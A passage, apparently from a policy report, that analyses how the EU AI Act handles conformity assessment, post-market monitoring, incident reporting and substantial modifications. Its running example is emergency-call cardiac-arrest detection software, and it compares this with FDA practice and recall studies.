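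The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, both for individual risks and for the system overall, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the final standard keeps this approach and the Commission cites it, the presumption of conformity will depend on whether a provider chose its threshold by a sound method, not on the threshold itself. Two companies could follow the standard equally well and set minimum sensitivities of 80% and 90%. That is probably unavoidable in a standard that covers every kind of high-risk system, from exam monitoring to border control.

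The prEN 18229 series is to cover trustworthiness. Part 1 deals with logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still unpublished when the May draft of prEN 18228 referred to it. Part 2 is to cover accuracy and robustness, so providers would expect to find guidance on metrics there. Until the Commission cites these standards, providers can use ideas from the drafts but gain no legal advantage from following them.

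If standards remain late or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications, but only if it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as standards, but unlike standards, they require a provider that departs from them to show that its own solution is at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

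To show that a system meets the cybersecurity requirement, a provider can also rely on a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme, or on compliance with the relevant parts of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Neither covers accuracy, so a secure system could still miss half of all cardiac arrests.

Commission guidelines could also help with metrics. Article 96 requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but sets no date for them. It sets a date of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining some of the AI Act's requirements with those for Section A products. Unlike a cited standard, guidelines create no presumption of conformity.

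### The dispute over self-assessment

The main objection to internal control is that the same company chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the system has passed, and it loses money if the system fails.

Internal control can miss errors even when everyone involved is honest, because reviewers tend to share the assumptions of the people they review. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in the Michigan test than Epic had reported, perhaps largely because the test used a different definition of sepsis. A colleague at Epic who accepted the company's definition could have checked every calculation and found no mistake.

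By drawing up the declaration of conformity, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance with Articles 8 to 15, and patients or their families may be able to claim damages under national and EU law. This gives the provider good reason to avoid failures that people will notice. The incentive is weaker for missed cardiac arrests, because a family that loses someone will rarely know that software was monitoring the call, let alone that it should have raised an alert.

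The Act also gives authorities access after the system is on sale. Market surveillance authorities can see all the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. They can obtain the source code if they need it to assess conformity and their other checks were not enough. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through these authorities and, if the documents are not enough, ask them to organise a technical test. Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain. With this access, an authority could recalculate the company's results or run the software on calls from another centre.

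However, most of this happens only after somebody becomes suspicious. Under Article 79, the authority must evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason" to think the system presents a risk. Dispatch centres will probably report software that raises too many false alerts, but they may not notice that it misses more cardiac arrests than the instructions suggest. If anyone finds that problem, the company will probably find it first, through its own monitoring.

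An authority that finds a breach must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the software, normally within 15 working days. This is a serious threat to a company that sells only one product. The deadline is also hard to meet, because a centre with 1,000 cardiac arrests a year needs more than three months to supply the 282 needed for a new test. A company that has kept a sealed batch of recordings can test a corrected version in time, but others may have to take their product off the market.

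Fines deter small companies less than the headline maximums would. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €4 million would therefore pay at most €120,000. If it thought an authority had a one in ten chance of discovering that its testing was inadequate, the expected fine would be at most €12,000. Collecting and labelling another 28,000 calls could easily cost more than that. Supplying incorrect or misleading information to an authority carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again with the lower maximum for smaller companies.

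The rules can change, because Article 43(6) empowers the Commission to extend the Annex VII procedure, or parts of it, to points 2 to 8 of Annex III. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or minimises risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament or the Council can block the change. The option to extend only parts of the procedure is useful because the Commission could require a notified body to examine the test evidence for emergency-call systems without also auditing each company's quality management.

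The Commission's power to require assessment by notified bodies would still take time to use, because the Commission would need evidence on how self-assessed systems perform, and providers of Annex III systems do not have to meet the requirements until December 2027. Notified bodies will also be busy with biometrics and regulated products, so requiring them to assess every recruitment tool could delay good systems as well as bad ones.

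Third-party assessment would not remove the provider's influence either. The company would still propose the metrics, choose the notified body and write most of the file, and the law sets no minimum sensitivity for the notified body to apply. But third-party assessment would let someone with no stake in the product's launch question the labels or ask for more data before patients depend on the software. For a system that can contribute to a death without anyone noticing, the arguments for relying on later enforcement seem too weak to justify omitting that check. They are more convincing where users can easily see and reverse errors.

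### Compliant systems that still present a risk

Even a correct assessment does not guarantee that a system is safe. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The market surveillance authority must then require the provider, or another company responsible for the system, to take appropriate measures to remove that risk.

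A system can meet Article 9, which requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and still be too risky. The provider judges that risk first, usually for all its customers together, and the authority may later see a danger that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen or that affects only some places. Suppose a rural centre that takes 10,000 calls a year uses System A, which raises false alerts on 2% of calls without a cardiac arrest. The centre will get about 198 false alerts a year. A city with many ambulances can handle that number, but if the rural centre has only one ambulance nearby, each unnecessary trip leaves everyone else in the area without cover.

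The authority could order the company to raise the operating threshold for such centres or to require dispatchers to confirm an alert before sending the ambulance. The company would have to correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, not only those in the country where the authority found the problem. The authority must also inform the Commission and the other Member States, and the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. The company cannot defeat the order by citing its declaration of conformity or the standards it followed, because Article 82 applies to systems that comply with the Act.

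## Monitoring and changing a system after it is sold

The company's test results start to go out of date once the first dispatch centre uses the software, because callers, phone networks and dispatchers' habits change, and the company changes the software itself. Article 72 requires the company, as provider, to keep checking that the system still meets Articles 8 to 15, and the rules on substantial modification determine when it has to repeat the conformity assessment.

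### What the provider must collect

The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. It does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces.

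Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where one program scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to set its alarm limits on the ward. If the first provider recalibrates its score, the second program may perform worse even though it has not changed. The emergency-call company would face the same problem if a centre fed the company's scores into software that prioritises ambulances.

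The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must exist before the system goes on sale. Planning this early also matters in practice, because the provider cannot later recover scores that the software never logged, and it will find it harder to obtain patient outcomes from a centre that has already signed a contract without agreeing to share them.

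The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to the emergency-call software. The company may depart from the template if its plan meets Article 72.

As part of risk management, Article 9(2)(c) requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from the monitoring data. If the data show that dispatchers drop correct suspicions when no alert appears, the provider has to assess that risk, take measures to reduce it and test whether they worked, as it would have done before the sale.

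### What the dispatch centre must do

The centre holds most of the useful data. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. The company can therefore use the instructions to influence what the centre tracks, for example by including a monthly list of confirmed cardiac arrests with the matching call numbers. Article 72 provides only that deployers "may" supply data, so the contract should settle the details, including the legal basis for sharing health data.

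Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. Six months can be too short. If a national registry takes a year to confirm which calls were cardiac arrests, the centre may already have deleted the system's scores for those calls. The company should ask the centre to keep the logs longer, as far as data protection law allows.

A centre that has reason to think the software may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend its use. "Risk" is narrower here than in ordinary usage, because Article 79(1) refers to EU product law, under which a product presents a risk only if the danger exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended use. A small fall in sensitivity would probably not qualify. This is sensible, because switching off software that still detects cardiac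 arrests that dispatchers miss could lead to deaths.

### How long it takes to notice a fall in sensitivity

The company should monitor the same metrics it used before the sale, with the same definitions. If it counted only arrests flagged within the first minute during testing but now counts those flagged at any point in the call, sensitivity will appear to rise even if the system has not improved.

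Suppose the system's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at a centre with 1,000 cardiac arrests a year. A single test planned in advance, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, would need about 70 arrests to detect the fall. But the company does not know when the fall will happen, so it has to test repeatedly. If it tests at the 5% level every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if sensitivity does not change.

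A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, allows the company to look after every arrest. A missed arrest is twice as likely if sensitivity is 80% than if it is 90% (0.20/0.10), while a flagged arrest is slightly less likely (0.80/0.90). The logarithms of these ratios are 0.69 and −0.12, or roughly 6 to −1. This gives a simple rule:

1. Start at zero.
2. Add 6 points for every missed arrest and subtract 1 for every flagged one, but never go below zero.
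3. Investigate when the total reaches 40.

At a sensitivity of 90%, the total tends to fall by 0.3 points per arrest (0.1 × 6 − 0.9), so it stays near zero. At 80%, it tends to rise by 0.4 points per arrest (0.2 × 6 − 0.8). At that rate it would go from 0 to 40 in 100 arrests, but because the total cannot drop below zero, it takes about 85 on average. If sensitivity does not fall, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 3,000 arrests, or once in three years at this centre.

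| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Arrests until the signal, on average | Centre with 1,000 arrests a year | Centre with 100 arrests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 2 weeks | 4 months |
| 80% | 85 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 85% | 235 | 3 months | 28 months |

These times are counted from when outcomes become available. If hospital records take two months to arrive, the larger centre will notice a fall to 80% after about three months. By then it will have had about 250 arrests, and the software will have missed about 50 of them instead of 25.

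A company with forty such centres could combine their data. If a faulty update affects all of them, the 85 arrests needed to detect it will accumulate in less than a day. But if sensitivity falls at only one centre, the combined figure drops from 90% to 89.75%, a change nobody would notice. The company therefore also needs a chart for each centre, and the forty charts will produce about 13 false alarms a year. Raising the limit from 40 points to 50 would cut these to about four, but the company would then have to wait for 110 arrests instead of 85.

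The misses that triggered the signal should not be used to estimate the new sensitivity, because the chart stops after a run of bad results and some of that run is usually bad luck. Arrests that occur after the signal give a fairer estimate.

### Watching inputs and reviewing calls

While it waits for outcomes, the company can monitor the software's inputs. Suppose a change of phone network raises the share of heavily compressed calls from 10% to 20%. The centre takes about 274 calls a day, so a daily share of 10% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and the company could detect the increase within a day. The company still wouldn't know whether sensitivity had fallen, but it would have good reason to test the software on compressed calls straight away. Monitoring inputs won't detect a change in what callers mean by the same words.

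Counting alerts is a poor substitute for measuring sensitivity. With 100,000 calls a year and a specificity of 98%, the software raises about 240 alerts a month when its sensitivity is 90% and about 232 when it is 80%. The monthly count varies randomly by about 15 alerts in either direction, so a drop of eight would be indistinguishable from chance.

People can also review recordings, but reviewing only the alerts shows how many were correct, not how many arrests were missed. The missed arrests are among the 97,000 calls without an alert. Only about 1 in 1,000 of those calls is a missed arrest when sensitivity is 90%, and 2 in 1,000 when it is 80%, so a random sample of 1,000 would not distinguish the two. Reviewers should concentrate on calls that scored just below the operating threshold and calls after which an ambulance crew started resuscitation. They also need a small random sample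 of the rest, in case a fault gives some arrests very low scores. To estimate sensitivity from this mix, the company has to weight each call by the inverse of its chance of selection.

### When alerts change the outcomes

Before the sale, the company compared the software's output with outcomes that the software could not influence. Once the software is in use, its alerts can change both the outcomes and the records of them.

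The problem is worst for systems that predict something preventable. Suppose a hospital program flags 80 of 100 patients who would otherwise develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 40 of those 80. The records then show 60 cases, of which the program flagged 40. Its measured sensitivity is 67% instead of 80%, and the 40 patients who avoided sepsis count as false alerts. If the provider retrains the program on these records, the new version may learn to treat those patients' warning signs as harmless.

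An alert can affect whether a cardiac arrest is recorded, even though it cannot prevent one that is already happening. Dispatchers who miss an arrest may send help too late for a resuscitation attempt, and some registries count only patients whom crews tried to resuscitate. If 30% of the arrests that the software misses go unrecorded for this reason, then for every 1,000 arrests, a true sensitivity of 90% will appear as 93% (900 of 970), and 80% will appear as 85% (800 of 940). The chart will therefore take longer to signal a fall in sensitivity.

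Comparing survival after flagged and unflagged cardiac arrests does not show whether the alerts help. In Copenhagen, the software missed more arrests when the caller could not reach the patient, and those patients would probably do worse with or without an alert.

A silent comparison runs a new version unseen beside the live one and tests both on the same calls. It works well when outcomes do not depend on the alerts. In the sepsis example it would be misleading, because the live program's alerts have already changed the records. A new version that flagged the same 40 patients would be counted as raising 40 false alerts, and one that ignored them would look more precise.

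Randomisation deals with this better. The company could agree with a centre to hide alerts on a random tenth of calls. That would give about 100 arrests a year whose records the alerts could not have affected, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within six percentage points. Comparing these calls with the others would also show whether alerts still help dispatchers, although one centre would need many years to detect an effect as small as the one in Copenhagen. Hiding alerts may deprive some patients of a benefit, so the company should obtain an ethical review and stop hiding them once the benefit is clear.

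### Correcting the system and reporting incidents

A signal on the chart is a reason to investigate but does not yet prove a breach. If the company confirms that sensitivity has fallen to 80%, below its own acceptance threshold of 85%, it can hardly claim that the software still conforms. Article 20 then requires it to act immediately and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If sensitivity has fallen only to 87%, the software still passes, but the 90% figure in the instructions for use is out of date and the company has to correct it.

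In Osborne Clarke's text, a withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching new customers, while a recall returns it to the provider, takes it out of service or disables it. If the system presents a risk under Article 79(1), the provider must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer who reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

A serious incident has its own deadlines. It is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73* sets these limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

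| Incident | Latest day for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Day 2 |
| Death of a person | Day 10 |
| Any other serious incident | Day 15 |

The provider must report earlier if it has already established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspecting a link is enough. The first report may be incomplete. The reporting period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a deployer that takes a week to tell the provider about a death may leave the provider only three days to report it. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately.

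For the emergency-call software, it is hard to decide which deaths the company should report. At a sensitivity of 90%, the software misses 100 of the centre's 1,000 cardiac arrests a year. If dispatchers also miss half of those and nine in ten of these patients die, an alert might have helped in about 45 deaths a year at one centre, though most of these patients would have died anyway. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system, so reporting none of these deaths would defeat its purpose, but reporting all 45 would overwhelm the authority. It would be reasonable for clinicians to review each death and for the company to report those where earlier recognition might realistically have changed the outcome, along with any unexpected rise in misses.

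Official guidance on causality would help. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September. The consultation ended on 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The draft covers causality and the moment when a provider becomes aware of an incident, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The page still listed the guidance as a draft after the amendment of July 2026.

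The company must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This can conflict with the duty to correct the software immediately. The company should keep an exact copy of every version, with its settings and logs, so that it can notify them, repair the live system the same day and still reproduce the fault.

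### Which changes need a new assessment

Repairing the software may require a new conformity assessment, because an unplanned change that affects compliance is a substantial modification. A change of the intended purpose is also a substantial modification. Schnurr reads Article 3(23)'s exception for planned changes as covering changes of purpose too. This reading makes little difference in practice, because a purpose that the provider planned and assessed from the start is already part of the assessed purpose.

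A system that gets worse without being changed has not undergone a substantial modification. If sensitivity drops because callers' phones have changed, Article 20 applies, and the company may need a new assessment only if it alters the software in response.

Article 43(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current deployer. However, Schnurr cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. If the company changes how the software processes speech, it would have to repeat its tests of sensitivity, but probably not its check that dispatchers can switch the software off.

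Under the same article, changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 128*, continuing to learn means "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A model that an engineer retrains and releases once a year does not seem to meet that description. But the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes generally, at least where the purpose stays the same, so planned manual retraining should be treated the same way.

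A useful plan has to be specific enough to assess, and "We will improve the model periodically" is not. For yearly retraining, the company could state which centres the new calls come from and how it trains the model, and require each version to show a sensitivity above 85% on at least 282 fresh arrests. It should also set limits for false alerts and for each important group of callers, and commit to keeping the old version if the new one fails.

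Article 96(1)(c) requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* shows no deadline for them. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced in January that the Commission would develop guidance on practical issues during the year, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists substantial modification among the planned topics. The Commission does not appear to have published any text on that topic by early December 2026. Schnurr wants the guidelines to list changes that do and do not qualify, similar to existing EU guidance on medical software. He also recommends that routine updates normally remain outside the regime. That would suit software companies, and Apple and Microsoft are among the supporters of the series in which his paper appeared, although they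 are not responsible for its content.

### Four changes to the software

Suppose the company retrains its model on last year's calls. If the plan covers this and the new version passes the planned tests, it needs no new assessment. Without a plan, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the retraining affects compliance. Overall sensitivity is not enough to determine that, because it could rise from 90% to 92% while sensitivity for non-native speakers falls from 80% to 65%. Schnurr lists retraining that changes accuracy for different groups as a change that may be substantial. It is less clear whether a pure improvement counts, because the Act refers to compliance being "affected", not reduced. Under the Blue Guide, the test is whether a change creates new hazards or raises risk, which suggests that a pure improvement does not count.

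Changing the operating threshold affects how many arrests the software catches and how many false alerts it raises, even though the code stays the same. If the company tested several settings between 0.5 and 0.7 and documented the results, a centre can choose any of them. A threshold of 0.3 would be an unplanned change that makes the declared accuracy wrong, and it would probably be a substantial modification. If the centre made that change itself, it would become the provider under Article 25 and would have to carry out the assessment. The company can prevent this by limiting the thresholds that customers can select.

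Selling the software to centres in a new hospital region may involve no technical change, but whether it requires a new assessment depends on the intended purpose. If the company assessed the software for Danish-speaking centres with a particular call-handling procedure, another region with the same language and procedure falls within that purpose, though the company should watch the first months closely. A German-speaking region falls outside it, so the company needs new tests and a new assessment even if the software already understands German. A Danish-speaking region with a different procedure is a less clear case. Schnurr considers it unclear how far a provider can expand a purpose within one use listed in Annex III, and the safest course is to treat any condition named in the instructions as a limit.

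The fourth change is the replacement of an underlying language model. If the software uses another company's model to interpret what callers say, a newer version could change the software's behaviour in ways nobody can predict from the old test results. Recital 128 gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The company could plan for the replacement by specifying the tests in advance, but it cannot describe or assess a model that does not yet exist. A plan might reasonably cover a minor update from the same supplier, but a new generation of the model should normally lead to a new assessment. The contract should prevent the supplier from replacing the model without notice, because otherwise the company could be selling a system it has never tested.

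Several small changes can add up to a large one, as in the earlier example of a series of slightly less sensitive products. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification. The company can run this check itself by comparing every version with the one it originally assessed.

### When an updated system is still the same system

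The philosopher Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, sees a question of identity behind these rules, because a substantial modification legally creates a new system. He proposes that a system remains the same over time if three things do:

- its function
- its "trustworthiness profile", the set of requirements that define when it works properly, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability
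- its "trustworthiness level", a measure of how well it meets those requirements as a whole.

Ferrario applies this to a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system. In his view, it is a different system unless the provider had determined the changes in advance, because the new constraints and explanations altered the profile. His argument is a useful caution against judging updates by accuracy alone.

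His third condition is harder to apply because, taken literally, it would treat the system as new after any fluctuation in performance. Ferrario therefore divides the level into a few broad bands and would consider a new assessment only when the system moves from one band to another. He combines accuracy, safety and other qualities into one measure, partly so that small dips do not cause unnecessary alarms. But a provider has to meet each of Articles 8 to 15, and better explanations cannot make up for software that misses twice as many cardiac arrests. The bands would be more useful if the provider set them separately for each metric. The proposal also treats a fall in performance as the end of the old system even when nobody has changed it, whereas the Act requires corrective action in that case.

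Ferrario also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system, and he finds no criterion for this in the Act. This matters for monitoring because if one centre uses a threshold of 0.5 and another 0.7, combining their missed arrests would give a sensitivity that applies to neither. When one centre reports a serious incident, the company also has to know which others run the same version with the same settings. It should therefore record the version and configuration with every alert.

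### Comparing versions on live calls

Software companies often release a new version to a random selection of users and compare the results with those of the old one. Schnurr notes that under the Act such a comparison could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, and that deployment could require a new conformity assessment. The classification should depend on what the new version changes and whether the company has already assessed that change, rather than on the random selection of users.

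If the assessed file covers both versions, comparing them counts as monitoring. The company could randomly assign each of its centres to one of two thresholds from the tested range, or give half of them a retrained model that has passed the planned tests. Other laws, such as those on research ethics, may still apply.

If the new version is a substantial modification, the company has to either complete a new assessment or run the comparison as a real-world test under Article 60, which requires consent that is difficult to handle in emergency calls. Recital 128 supports using Article 60 here because it treats the modified system as new.

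Often the company will not know whether a new version affects compliance until it compares that version with the old one. It should start with recorded calls. Comparing sensitivity on these also takes far fewer arrests, because both versions can process the same ones. Suppose the new version catches 92% and the old one 90%, and they disagree on 6% of arrests. To detect the difference with a 5% two-sided error rate and 80% power, the company needs about 1,200 recorded arrests. A live comparison that assigns each call to one version needs about 6,400. The company needs live calls only to learn how dispatchers respond, and by then it should know enough to classify the change.

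### Planned changes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed system for planned changes. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

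- a description of the planned modifications, including whether they will be automatic and whether they will apply to all devices or only some
- a protocol for data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The modified device must generally stay within its original intended use. Such a plan could therefore include a threshold adjustment or yearly retraining, but not an extension from cardiac arrests to strokes.

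The American plan resembles the one that the emergency-call company would put in its file, but the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale and can object if the tests are too weak. Under internal control in the EU, the company approves its own plan, so a permissive one could exempt years of changes from a new assessment without any outsider having read it. The two approaches are much closer for systems that a notified body assesses. A European provider that wants its plan to withstand a later inspection could reasonably follow the FDA's three-part structure.

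Neither regulatory system has settled how to monitor performance after the sale. On 30 September 2025 the FDA requested public comments by 1 December on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. It asked which metrics and data sources manufacturers and hospitals use, how they detect a decline, what triggers a response and how users' behaviour affects the results. The request proposed no new requirements.

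## How much should be proved before sale and how much in use

The Act requires evidence both before and after a sale, but it sets no required level of performance. A company could therefore test its emergency-call software for five years, or sell it after one adequate test and rely on monitoring. The three main positions on how to balance the two are to require strong proof before sale, to rely more on evidence from use, and to release systems in stages.

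### Strong proof before sale

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed that a federal agency approve the most dangerous algorithms before sale, much as the FDA approves medicines. The case for such a rule rests on three premises:

1. Some harm is irreversible.
2. The people who suffer it did not choose the risk.
3. Companies have less reason to look for faults once they are selling the product.

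If a patient dies because a dispatcher trusted software that raised no alert, nothing can make up for that death. Critics answer that a death is just as irreversible if it happens while useful software is waiting for approval. Defenders can reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Many people accept that moral claim, but it does not follow from irreversibility.

Callers can't choose their dispatch centre and rarely know that software is listening. They didn't choose the existing service either, and its dispatchers miss a quarter of cardiac arrests in the running example. However, a public authority answers for that service, whereas a company profits from the new risk it adds. An independent check before sale can partly replace the consent that callers can't give, but self-assessment provides no such check.

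Some evidence supports the premise about incentives. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that investors value a start-up more for its regulatory clearance than for evidence of benefit, and that payers cover cleared devices regardless of outcomes. They searched for trials of every AI device authorised in the United States by 5 December 2025 and linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three of those trials had patient outcomes such as death or serious illness as their main measure. The researchers relied on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed trials that the summaries leave out.

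Companies have reasons to keep looking for faults after a sale, including lawsuits, their reputation and the duty to monitor, but these are weaker when a fault is as hard to notice as a missed cardiac arrest. The figures only partly support the premise. They suggest that companies rarely run outcome trials unless the law requires them, but not that companies look harder for faults before a sale than after it.

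### More reliance on evidence from use

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic defence of learning from use in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that if a society forbids anything not yet proved safe, it also loses the knowledge it would have gained from small errors. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) applied similar reasoning to digital technology.

The argument for selling earlier starts from the claim that tests cannot reproduce real settings. The Copenhagen trial supports this claim, since alerts that looked valuable on recordings made little measurable difference to dispatchers. But a company can run a trial like that before sale. Defenders of earlier sale can reply that a trial under Article 60 lasts a year at most and covers only a few centres. That is true, but it supports making trials easier at least as much as it supports selling earlier.

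The argument about rare failures is stronger. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Software faults can pose the same problem on a smaller scale. By the success-run formula, it takes about 30,000 fault-free calls to show, with the same confidence, that a fault affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. A centre with 100,000 calls a year handles that many in less than four months.

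Large numbers of cases help only if someone records the failures, though. Anyone who favours earlier sale should therefore also want the law to make centres share patient outcomes, which Article 72 does not do.

The remaining premise is that delay withholds benefits. Kalra and Groves argued this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by modelling the introduction of self-driving cars. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. But the model assumes the cars are safer, which a test is supposed to establish. Defenders of earlier release can answer that a probable benefit also counts. How much it counts depends on the product. Delaying AI support in breast screening would have denied radiologists a 44% reduction in reading, while the Copenhagen results suggest that patients would have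 lost little if the alerts had been delayed.

### Release in stages

In *Adaptive Licensing* (2012), Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency and colleagues proposed that regulators first license a medicine for a limited group of patients and widen the licence as evidence accumulated. The emergency-call company could similarly start with four dispatch centres and add thirty-six later. Under the Act it would still need a conformity assessment before supplying the first four, unless it ran them as a real-world test.

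Limited use should produce evidence that laboratory tests cannot. The first centres may be unusual, because keen customers volunteer first, but the company can choose them by lot and compare them with those still waiting. Starting with a few centres also exposes fewer people while the system's effects are most uncertain. These people bear a risk for everyone else, and selecting centres by lot makes this fairer but doesn't let them decide whether to take part. They will also be the first to benefit if the software works.

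The weakest premise is that somebody will stop the release if the evidence is bad or never arrives. Medicines offer the longest record of this. Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to some medicines based on a measure reasonably likely to predict benefit, such as tumour shrinkage. The manufacturer must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. The EU has had a similar procedure, conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. It is open to medicines for unmet medical needs, and each authorisation lasts one year and can be renewed.

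Many of the follow-up trials have been late:

- The US health department's Office of Inspector General (2022), in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, found unfinished trials for 104 of 278 approved applications. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date.
- Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%), yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to full approval.
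- The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation* (2017) covers the first ten years of the EU procedure. Of 30 authorisations, 11 had become standard ones, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The authorities had not revoked any.

Some of these medicines were recent, so their unfinished trials may not be overdue. Regulators also act on bad results, but slowly. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In December 2022 the US Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

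Software has some advantages over medicines here, because a company can switch it off remotely and have it log every case. But a medicine with conditional approval has already been tested in patients, and a regulator decides whether to renew the approval. The emergency-call software has no outside approval that could expire, so a staged release would depend on the company's willingness to stop, unless its contracts with dispatch centres ended automatically if the evidence did not appear.

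### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices in the United States provide some evidence on whether weak proof before sale leads to problems afterwards. Nearly all AI devices there reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. It does not require a prospective study, which follows new patients instead of using stored data.

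In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used the FDA's public summaries to classify each device as having no clinical validation, validation on past data or a prospective trial. A US recall can be a correction, such as a software update, that leaves the device in use.

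Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 79 of those recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6).

The study cannot show that missing validation caused the recalls. A company may have validated a device without the public summary mentioning it. Users have more chances to find faults in widely used devices, and a company that monitors its products well may recall more of them. At least 27 of the recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which a test of an algorithm's accuracy would probably not reveal. There is also no sign that prospective trials work better than tests on past data. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recalls each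 after prospective trials and 1.9 after tests on past data, compared with 3.4 for those with no reported validation.

A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told the university's press office that regulators should require human studies first or grant "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (Optometry Times, 2025). Expiring approvals would be a form of staged release.

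A later study weakens the statistical case somewhat. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
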